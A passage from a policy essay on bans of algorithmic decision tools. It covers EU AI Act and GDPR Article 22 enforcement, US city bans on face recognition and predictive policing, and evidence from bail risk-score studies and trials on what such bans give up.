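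Most systems that avoid a ban through an exception are high-risk, so the Act imposes separate duties on them, but the 2026 regulation postponed many of these duties. Certain users must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights only from 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Public authorities that already use such systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the Act. For now, few of the Act's other rules may apply to a tool that falls just outside Article 5, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

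### Has anyone enforced Article 5?

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million.

Sources disagree about when authorities could start imposing these fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025, while the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The dates differ because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect in 2025, but the chapter giving authorities most of their investigative powers took effect a year later.

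Many national authorities were not ready on either date. Member states had to name theirs by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. These authorities oversee most of the tools that score welfare applicants, employees and suspects. The Commission's AI Office oversees systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, demand data and impose daily penalties on companies that don't cooperate.

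About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under Article 5. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared in October, but the incidents were safety failures at AI laboratories. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed as a result. National officials shared their experience with prohibited practices at a meeting in November 2026 but announced no fines.

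The lack of cases does not show whether the bans have worked, just as a missing audit in New York does not show whether an employer broke the law. Some companies may have avoided a case by withdrawing products or never launching them in Europe.

### The older European rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers a much wider range of everyday decisions than Article 5 of the AI Act. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone credit or rejecting a job application can qualify. The rule allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person gives explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, put their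 case and contest the result.

For years, organisations seemed able to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having software produce a score and an employee make the final decision. The Court of Justice limited this option in a judgment of 7 December 2023 on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a loan to a person the court calls OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision, since the lender had refused the loan.

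The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender could say that a person had made the decision and could not explain a score it had not calculated. SCHUFA could explain the score but would say that it had not decided anything. The court also read Article 22 as prohibiting such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never invokes it.

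The judgment gives no percentage for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets the test. The test would be harder to apply to an office like Allegheny's, where staff followed 61 percent of the automatic recommendations to investigate. The 39 percent they did not follow could be evidence of independent judgement, but the score may still have changed many decisions. A court would need to know what staff would have done without the score, and few agencies measure this.

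In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rule as part of a wider package, described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission's draft would state when organisations may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this weakens a prohibition that has limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, described it as a move away from a general ban.

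The three grounds for allowing a decision would remain, so the reversal might be largely symbolic. A change to the first ground would probably matter more. A lender that could have employees review applications now has difficulty arguing that automation is "necessary" for the contract. Under the Commission's draft, the lender could automate the decision even if a person could have made it. Since a person can make almost any lending decision, this would remove much of the current limit.

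EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a compromise draft among the member states had dropped the change by March 2026. Government representatives were due to approve a negotiating position on 26 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They took the item off the agenda, and Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Ireland, which held the Council's presidency from July, would have to continue the work. The existing Article 22 applies until the member states and the Parliament agree on a text.

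Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since replaced most of the regulation's general ban on fully automated decisions with procedural safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps that ban only for significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations may automate most other decisions if they inform people, let them respond and offer human intervention.

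### American bans on police tools

San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own use of face recognition in May 2019. The ordinance forbids city departments to obtain, keep, access or use the technology or information that comes from it. It also made city employees' newer iPhones illegal, because they unlock by recognising their owner's face, so the supervisors added an exception later that year. More than a dozen other cities, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis, passed bans over the next two years. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants.

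A city cannot bind the state police, the FBI or the next town, so a ban's effect depends partly on its rules on outside help. Boston's ordinance forbids officials to ask another agency for a search, but police may use a match as evidence in a specific investigation if nobody working for the city requested it. Boston's detectives can therefore follow up a name that a neighbouring force volunteers, but they break the law if they email that force a photograph and ask who it is. An outsider can check whether they comply only by reading the emails.

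Santa Cruz, California, passed the first American ban on predictive policing in June 2020. The city had been an early customer of PredPol, a company whose software predicted where crimes would occur, but its police chief had suspended the program in 2017, so the police were no longer using it when the ban passed. The ban covers predictions about places as well as people, which makes it broader than Europe's. However, the city council can still approve a tool if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the tool and that the tool will not perpetuate bias, so the ordinance is closer to a moratorium than a permanent ban. Oakland banned predictive policing in January 2021.

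### Bans on a single use

Newer American laws often ban one use of a technology rather than the technology itself. In 2024 San Francisco prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that uses competitors' non-public data. The main target was RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords. Federal prosecutors accused the company of helping those landlords avoid competing. Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Seattle passed similar bans.

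A rule that covers only non-public data lets a company remove private data from its product and go on recommending rents from public listings. RealPage said it had already made this change. The change removes the harm if it comes from landlords sharing secrets, but much of the harm could remain if it comes from many landlords following the same advice. New York State took the second view in October 2025 and passed a law that applies whether the data is public or private. RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the law violates its freedom of speech.

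In Nebraska, health insurers may not use software as the "sole basis" for refusing care on medical grounds. A 2025 Texas law goes further by forbidding insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make such a refusal "wholly or partly", although they may use one for administrative work and fraud detection. If a doctor spent ten seconds reading software's recommendation to refuse a scan and then agreed, a Nebraska insurer could argue that the software was not the sole basis for the refusal. In Texas, that argument would fail if the recommendation formed part of the decision.

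California's law, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. It also forbids insurers' software from basing its determination solely on group data. This partly addresses the objection that a score judges people by what others did, but the word "solely" again weakens the rule, because software that also considers the patient's own records can comply.

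Since August 2025, Illinois has banned anyone from offering therapy by AI, a use of computers that Weizenbaum and McCarthy argued about in 1976. Licensed therapists in the state may not let software make therapeutic decisions on its own, but they may still use it for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes.

### Repeals, exceptions and survivals

| Place | Ban on police face recognition | What happened next |
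|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2019 | In 2024 voters gave police more freedom to try new surveillance technology |
| California, body cameras only | January 2020 | The moratorium expired in January 2023 |
| Boston | June 2020 | No repeal by the end of 2025 |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | No repeal by the end of 2025 |
| Vermont | October 2020 | In 2021 legislators added an exception for child sexual exploitation |
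| New Orleans | December 2020 | In July 2022 the council allowed searches for violent crimes |
| Virginia, local police | July 2021 | In July 2022 a new law allowed many uses |

Virginia's ban on local police using face recognition lasted a year. It applied unless a state law expressly allowed the technology, and legislators then passed such a law. Police may now use an algorithm that scores at least 98 percent for "true positives" in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups. They may not track people in real time or use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant.

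The 98 percent standard mostly measures the wrong error. It limits how often the software misses the person it is looking for, but innocent people face arrest because of false matches. A program that finds 99 of every 100 people who are in the database could meet the standard even if it also returns a wrong name for half of those who are not. The requirement of little variation between groups might exclude some such programs, but not one that wrongly matched every group equally often.

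New Orleans repealed its ban after 19 months, during a sharp rise in violent crime. The new ordinance required police to report how they used the technology, and Politico obtained the records for roughly the first ten months. Of 19 search requests, 15 went through, all but one for Black suspects. Nine searches found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. The searches led to one arrest. These numbers are too small to establish an error rate, but they give little support to the claim that the ban had kept police from solving many violent crimes.

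In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that police in the city had been receiving phone alerts from live face recognition, which a private non-profit group, Project NOLA, ran on more than 200 cameras. The 2022 ordinance allowed searches for specific suspects, not continuous scanning of everyone who walked past. The police superintendent had paused the alerts that April, and some council members then proposed to legalise them. These events give some support to Selinger and Hartzog's fear that limits on face recognition will not last, since the city moved from a ban to limited use and then to live scanning within about two years. They also show that a ban needs enforcement, because the officers ignored a limit that was still in force.

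San Francisco's change was less direct. Proposition E, which voters approved in March 2024, lets police try a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. It also makes drones and public cameras easier for them to use. Opponents warned that the measure weakened the city's face recognition ban, although it did not repeal the ban outright.

Officers had already found a way around that ban. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches since 2019, none of which produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force. These counts include only the requests that reporters could find in public records. A city could get a more reliable count by requiring every outside agency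 to log who asked for each search.

Companies can also sell a product that does the same job by other means. In May 2025, *MIT Technology Review* described Track, a Veritone program that follows people through video by their body size, hair, clothes and bags instead of their faces. A ban that covers only technology that uses faces may not apply to Track, even though police could use it to follow a protester across a city. A legislature could instead forbid tracking people in public by any automatic means, but that would also cover a store's program for finding lost children.

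A ban on PredPol by name would now be useless, because the company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which had just changed its own name from ShotSpotter and already sold software for directing patrols, took over some of Geolitica's staff and technology. Santa Cruz's ban defines predictive policing by what the software does, so it applies whatever the software is called.

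The bans in Boston and Portland lasted while other places were backing down from theirs. There are too few cases to say why with much confidence. Violent crime rose in many American cities in 2020 and 2021, including some that kept their bans, so rising crime cannot be the whole explanation. It may have helped that police in some of these cities had hardly used the technology before, so the bans took little away from them.

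### What changed after the bans?

No published study appears to measure how any of these bans affected crime, arrests or wrongful arrests. Comparing cities that passed bans with similar cities that did not would be difficult, because many of the bans began in 2020, when the pandemic and a rise in murders changed policing everywhere. Police in cities with bans could also sometimes have searches run elsewhere, so the comparison would partly be between open and hidden use.

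The effect may also be too small to detect in citywide crime figures. New Orleans had more than 200 murders and thousands of other violent crimes in 2022, and its police completed 15 searches in most of a year. Even if every search had solved a case, the change would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. It would be more useful to study individual cases to see what detectives did when a search was unavailable and whether they found the suspect another way.

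The records for such a study are scarcest where bans are in force. New Orleans learned how often its searches failed because the ordinance that ended the ban also required reports. A city with a ban has no official searches to count, and officers who get around it by asking a neighbouring force for help have good reason not to record it.

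## What benefits does a ban give up?

Nobody has measured what benefits the existing bans give up, so the case that they give up any rests mostly on comparing software with the people it would assist or replace. Defenders of scores argue that officials are biased and treat similar cases differently, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers. They say a good score gives the same result for the same facts and ranks people by risk more accurately. If so, a ban allows avoidable harm to continue. Judges will keep jailing people who would have come to court, and doctors will keep sending home patients who are having heart attacks. These mistakes attract less attention than a faulty algorithm's, partly because hardly anyone publishes officials' error rates.

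### Meehl's comparison

The comparison predates the computer. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would violate parole. He chose 21 factors, such as a man's age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, scored each as 0 or 1, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*).

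Burgess then compared his method with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men.

| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist A | 85% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist B | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

Burgess's point system was only slightly better than Psychiatrist A at predicting success and only tied with Psychiatrist B at predicting violations, but neither psychiatrist matched it on both. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a forecast for every man.

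The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this study and about a dozen others in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert or a statistical rule predicts better when both have the same information about a person and there are only a few possible outcomes. Meehl concluded that the rule would never do worse, and later reviews mostly support him. In 2000 Grove and colleagues examined 136 predictions. The rule was more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, the expert was more accurate by that much in less than 6 percent, and the two were close in the rest.

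Recht thinks this result follows almost by definition from judging forecasters on their averages. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and 70 of them will appear in court. A rule that predicts everyone will appear is right 70 times. An expert who sees only the same records cannot tell the 70 from the 30. If she picks 30 people on a hunch and predicts that they will not appear and the rest will, her predictions will on average be correct for 9 of those 30 and 49 of the other 70, or 58 in total.

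An expert can therefore beat the rule only by using information it lacks. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the statistics. Officials often know things that are not in the file, and the closest studies of whether this helps them are of American bail hearings.

### The New York simulation

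Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York's law told judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict that risk from the current charge, the criminal record and other facts available to the judge. They had data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and tested the model on cases not used in training.

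The judges often disagreed with the model's ranking. They released 48.5 percent of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released then missed court. But these figures don't show how the model would have done in the judges' place, because nobody knows whether the defendants they jailed would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says it arises because the data come from the same decision system that researchers want to improve.

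Kleinberg and colleagues first avoided the problem by comparing judges. Cases go to whichever judge is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, whose behaviour was on record, and asked whom a stricter judge should jail next. A judge who ranked people correctly would start with the riskiest, but the stricter judges picked their extra detainees from the whole range of risk. Their jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher than the lenient judges' rate, and their defendants missed 18.7 percent fewer court dates. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by raising the jailing rate only 6.3 points. This comparison doesn't involve releasing anyone a judge had jailed, so it doesn't require guessing how those people would have behaved.

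The study's best-known figures come from simulating a policy of releasing people strictly in order of predicted risk. The researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. At the judges' release rate, the simulated policy led to 24.7 percent fewer missed court dates. With the number of missed dates held constant, it jailed 41.8 percent fewer people, and it could reduce racial disparities in jail at the same time. For New York, Kleinberg and colleagues use "crime" as shorthand for a missed court date, which makes the first result sound more dramatic than it is. However, the simulated policy also reduced rearrests, including those for violent crimes.

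Suppose 100 defendants have the same record, and a judge releases 80 of them, of whom 16 miss court. Under the simulation's assumption, the 20 jailed defendants would have missed court at the same rate if released, which means 4 of them. But if the judge jailed those 20 because they had talked about leaving the state, the true number might be 15, and releasing them would lead to far more missed court dates than the simulation predicts.

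Kleinberg and colleagues report similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges know. They also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Decisions based on this model, which used only the recorded facts, were much better than the judges' own. Unrecorded factors, perhaps the judges' mood or a defendant's appearance, seem to have misled the judges more often than they helped.

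A later analysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan supports a smaller claim. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), who review the research on courtroom risk scores in *Man and Machine*, he estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes improved the results, but whether it was better to let it decide every case depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

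### Why the benefit came out as "infinite"

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, put a price on these gains. They use a measure called the marginal value of public funds (MVPF), which divides a policy's benefit to people by its net cost to the government:

MVPF = Δ*W* / (Δ*E* − Δ*C*)

Here Δ*W* is the benefit, Δ*E* is what the government spends on the tool, and Δ*C* is what the tool saves the government. The calculation for a bail score in New York City is as follows.

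| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detentions avoided per year | 20,000 hearings × 50% detained × 40% fewer × ¼ | 1,000 |
| Benefit to each person spared jail | $2,200 for freedom + $1,000 in later earnings | $3,200 |
| Public saving per detention avoided | 115 days × $1,500 a day × 20% | $34,500 |
| Total benefit per year (Δ*W*) | 1,000 × $3,200 | $3.2 million |
| Total saving per year (Δ*C*) | 1,000 × $34,500 | $34.5 million |
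| Cost of the tool per year (Δ*E*) | $2.7 million in news reports, raised to be cautious | $4 million |

The ratio is $3.2 million divided by −$30.5 million ($4 million minus $34.5 million). Economists call the value infinite when a policy helps people and saves money, because a negative ratio would make the policy look bad. "Infinite" here means only that the policy pays for itself. Of the 130 policies in the database that Ludwig and colleagues use for comparison, 19 have an infinite value. The estimated net gain is $33.7 million a year.

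The 1,000 avoided detentions are an estimate. The 40 percent comes from the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, and the factor of one quarter is an assumption about how much of the benefit would remain once judges could overrule the tool. Even if the estimate is much too high, the savings could still cover the $4 million, since that would take only 116 avoided detentions a year. If the tool changed nothing, the city would lose that money.

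The saving per detention is also uncertain. Ludwig and colleagues count only 20 percent of the average cost of a day in jail, because a jail with one prisoner fewer still needs its guards and buildings. But they note that staffing at New York's Rikers Island jail hardly changed even as the number of prisoners fell sharply. If the true share were 2 percent, the city would save $3.45 million and the tool would no longer pay for itself. It would have a net cost of $0.55 million and a ratio of 5.8, which is still a good return.

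Freedom is valued at about $19 a day, based on an estimate of what defendants would pay to avoid jail. Poor people cannot pay much, so the figure probably understates what they lose. A higher figure would strengthen the case for jailing fewer people, with or without an algorithm.

Since 2019, New York has used an updated tool that Ludwig's research centre helped to build. On recent data, the old tool recommended release for 31.7 percent of Black defendants and 41.1 percent of white defendants, while the new tool recommended it for 83.9 percent and 83.5 percent. Better ranking probably doesn't explain all of this increase, because the developers also set the new threshold to release as many people as possible without increasing misconduct. The city could have loosened the old tool's threshold without building a new model.

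Ludwig and colleagues call for more research and careful trials, not for governments to adopt such tools everywhere. This is a more modest claim than "infinite" suggests, but it is still an objection to any ban that would prevent the trials.

### What happened in real courts

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial on the Public Safety Assessment bail score. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) and believe it was the first randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires a promise to return to court but no payment.

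Random assignment makes it possible to compare errors without guessing what any particular defendant would have done. Suppose a judge who doesn't see the score gives signature bonds to 750 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 150 offend and 600 do not. With the score, the judge gives bonds to 740 of another 1,000, of whom 145 offend and 595 do not. Because defendants were assigned at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would not offend on a signature bond. In the group with the score, about five more of those people received cash bail unnecessarily, while five fewer people offended after getting a signature bond, so the total number of errors is about the same.

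*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time without the score and 75.5 percent with it. The score did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. Following the tool automatically would have been worse than leaving the judge alone, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

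In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found similar outcomes whether or not judges saw a defendant's risk score. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45 percent received signature bonds when the judge saw the score and 58 percent when the judge did not. Yet 28 percent of all defendants in the group with the score were accused of new crimes, against 27 percent in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

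They offer two tentative explanations. The tool did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and the type of bail seems to have affected the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. If the second is right, even a perfect forecast would have achieved little, because the judge's decision hardly affected how defendants behaved.

The trial does not refute the New York simulation. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors, while Kleinberg and colleagues used a far more complex model, and the trial looked at cash bail while the simulation looked at detention. But courts mostly use simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use for predicting crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The pretrial tools in one review scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.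 A ban on the tools courts now use would therefore give up less than the New York figures suggest.

Some of the possible benefit disappears because judges overrule the tools. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a score that Virginia introduced to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations, and when they did, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than similar white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac detected no net change in crime or incarceration. Their more tentative simulation suggests that if judges had followed every recommendation, they would have imposed fewer and shorter prison terms, with slightly more reoffending.

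Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city were right to overrule a bail algorithm. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being lenient. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70 percent of the judges could have done at least as well by overruling it at random.

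The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, and they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A court might gain more by training its judges or choosing them differently than by giving every judge the algorithm's score.

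This is the strongest field evidence that discretion makes decisions worse, although Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. They also compared the judges with software deciding alone, which American courts do not allow. A ban on showing scores to judges would therefore give up only the smaller benefit, if any, that judges get from seeing them.

People may also be worse at prediction than one famous experiment suggested. Dressel and Farid's volunteers predicted as well as COMPAS, but the researchers told them after each guess whether they were right. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people did considerably worse in later experiments without this feedback, which real judges seldom get so quickly.

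Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this research and concluded that scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite an earlier review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of them had a serious risk of bias. They also found no sign that judges rely on scores too heavily. Because a tool that judges mostly disregard can do little good or harm, these findings weaken the argument against a ban as well as one argument for it.

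Allegheny County's child-welfare figures look more promising. About half of the highest-risk children investigated later entered foster care, compared with 1 percent of the lowest-risk ones. If those rates also held for the calls that screeners dismissed before they had the tool, investigating 100 highest-risk children instead of 100 lowest-risk ones would reach about 50 children who would later enter foster care, rather than one.

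The rates may not hold, for the same reason as in New York. Screeners may have dismissed calls about some high-scoring families because the complaints were trivial. The county's figures also use foster care placement as a proxy for harm, so they show that the score ranks families well, but not how many children are safer because of it.

### Changing the policy instead

All these studies compare officials deciding without a score to either the score alone or officials who use it. Critics reply that a government can also change the decision itself. A county that wants to jail fewer people before trial can stop requiring cash bail, whether or not it can predict who will return to court.

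One study from Kentucky suggests that a score's influence may have little to do with prediction. The economist Albright compared bail decisions made with and without algorithmic recommendations, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if the defendant offends. If so, a law that makes release the default could protect judges in the same way without scoring anyone.

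In September 2023, Illinois became the first state to end cash bail completely. Defendants there go home before trial, sometimes with conditions, unless prosecutors ask for detention and persuade a judge at a hearing. Courts may still consult a risk score, but they may not detain anyone based on the score alone.

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, has a longer record with a narrower reform that ended cash bail for most misdemeanours. According to the Wilson Center's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*, more than 60 percent of people arrested for misdemeanours in 2015 stayed in jail until their cases ended. That share later fell to about 10 percent, a drop of more than 80 percent and about twice the reduction in the New York simulation. The two are not strictly comparable, because Harris County's reform covered only minor offences and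 the simulation held missed court dates constant. Comparing one county before and after a reform also cannot rule out other causes.

In 2017, New Jersey adopted a risk score and, at the same time, nearly stopped using cash bail. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67 percent, but warn that the effect of such scores is hard to separate from that of wider reforms. California voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, after some campaigners warned that the assessments were biased and inaccurate. The vote put no other policy in place, so California kept cash bail. People who oppose a score because a better policy exists still have to get that policy adopted.

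A government handing out help can often choose between identifying who would benefit more accurately and helping more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) compares the two with a simple formula. Suppose a programme has places for a share *α* of the population, and its model explains a share *γ*² of the variation in how much people would benefit. Under standard statistical assumptions, the value of slightly more places, divided by the value of a slightly better model, is about *γ*/*α*. If a school district can tutor 2 percent of its pupils and its model explains 9 percent of the variation, the ratio is 0.3/0.02 = 15. More tutors are then the better investment unless they cost over 15 times as much as the matching improvement in the model.

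In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study a related problem in which an agency wants to find the people in greatest need. Suppose an employment office wants to find the fifth of jobseekers who will be out of work longest. It can interview one jobseeker in five, and its predictive model explains 25 percent of the variation in unemployment. Under the simplest version of the paper's theoretical model, the office would find about 44 percent of the people it is looking for. A predictive model that explained 45 percent of the variation would raise that figure to about 54 percent, while interviewing two jobseekers in five instead would raise it to about 69 percent.

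The same pattern appeared in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Adding interviews generally found more people than improving the model did, except when the model explained almost nothing or almost everything. A score can therefore be very useful to an office that has no other way to set priorities, but improving it further may help less than hiring another caseworker.

These results do not apply to bail, because Perdomo limits the argument to things that benefit most recipients, and jailing more people does not improve access to a benefit. Money also can't remove every shortage. A hospital with too few donated kidneys has to choose among patients whatever its budget, so better predictions may be more useful there than in a tutoring programme.

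### Where the lost benefit is clearest

Some of the best evidence of the benefits a ban would give up comes from a college-placement algorithm. Many American colleges use a test to decide whether new students must take remedial courses, which cost money but earn no credit towards a degree. Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez ran a randomised trial at seven colleges of an algorithm that considers more of each student's academic background. Ludwig and colleagues report that it raised the share of students placed directly into college-level courses by 2.6 percentage points in mathematics and 13.6 in English, with no fall in pass rates. It also narrowed racial and ethnic gaps. Students saved $150 each on average, and the government saved $230 per student using a tool that cost $140.

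This evidence is stronger than the evidence on bail because the researchers observed the results of an experiment instead of simulating them, and could see whether students passed the courses in which the algorithm placed them. The stakes are also lower, since a wrong placement can waste a term but doesn't put anyone in jail. The alternative to the algorithm was a test score with a cutoff, so forbidding the algorithm would return students to a cruder automated rule, unless the law forbade that too.

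Other uses have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Advisers worked with the students, so the predictions account for only part of the gain. Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out seems to have had little or no effect on their success. In an employment programme, caseworkers largely ignored software that recommended the best course for each jobseeker.

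Better-targeted safety inspections could be another large benefit, though the evidence comes from past records. The US workplace safety agency chooses which sites to inspect partly by their recent injury counts. Johnson and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could choose better and prevent at least 15,934 serious injuries, which Ludwig and colleagues value at $844 million. The software would rank workplaces, so a ban on scoring people need not cover it, and the objection to judging a person by what others did does not apply.

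In medicine, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that an algorithm predicted heart attacks far more accurately than emergency doctors did. Ludwig and colleagues calculate from this work that the United States could save $4.8 billion a year, without making patients worse off overall, by giving about a third fewer heart tests to patients in Medicare, its public insurance programme for older people. Part of that saving comes from a stricter rule about when a test is worth its cost, which hospitals could adopt without an algorithm. Nobody yet knows how closely doctors would follow the software.

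The evidence that a ban would give up real benefits is strongest where a score helps to allocate assistance or opportunities, mistakes do limited damage, and researchers can observe the results of an experiment. It is much weaker for bail and sentencing, where simulations predict large gains but courts have gained little from the scores they actually used. On present evidence, a legislature that forbade judges to detain people on the basis of a score would give up a mostly hypothetical benefit. If it banned all automated decisions about people, it would also give up the measured benefits of the college-placement tool. Better models might produce the predicted gains in bail, but courts couldn't find out under a ban with no exception for experiments.

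## Who should have to prove their case before a tool is used?

Legislatures have to make rules for bail scores before anyone knows whether a better score would help real courts. Whoever has the burden of proof loses when the evidence is thin, so it matters a great deal which side the rule places it on. Wang and colleagues, for example, found only partial evidence of flaws in Velogica, a life-insurance score, and attributed such gaps partly to developers' secrecy. If critics have to prove harm, insurers may go on using Velogica, and its developer benefits from its own secrecy. Requiring the developer to prove that the score is sound would instead keep it off the market for lack of evidence.

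### Precaution and Sunstein's objection

The best-known argument for putting the burden of proof on developers comes from environmental law. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild form of the "precautionary principle": governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. The *Wingspread Statement*, written by scientists, officials and activists in 1998 and published by the American environmental network SEHN, goes further. It requires the people who propose a hazardous activity, rather than the public, to prove their case. The proposers must also consider alternatives, including not going ahead.

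Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the mild form of the principle as a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down. He rejects the strong form, under which a regulator must avoid every course that might do serious harm, because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Long testing of a new medicine protects patients from a bad drug, but patients whom a good drug would have saved die in the meantime. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems workable only because people notice the danger in front of them and overlook both the benefits they would lose and the risks of the substitute.

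Amsterdam's experience supports him. The city avoided the risks of Smart Check by going back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased.

But the objection works best against a rule to avoid every risk. A burden of proof is narrower, since it requires one party to produce evidence and settles what happens if that party fails. It may be too strict, but it gives guidance. Sunstein himself cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's argument for it, that the proponent of an activity is best placed to produce the information. This is especially true of scoring software, because the developer has the code and often the data.

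*The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) argues against making precaution the default. It calls precaution "permissioned innovation" and argues that a society which forbids trial and error loses the discoveries that come from it. That is a good argument for software whose errors affect the people who chose to use it, such as a film recommender. It is weaker for a bail score, because the defendant suffers from errors in a tool that the court chose to try.

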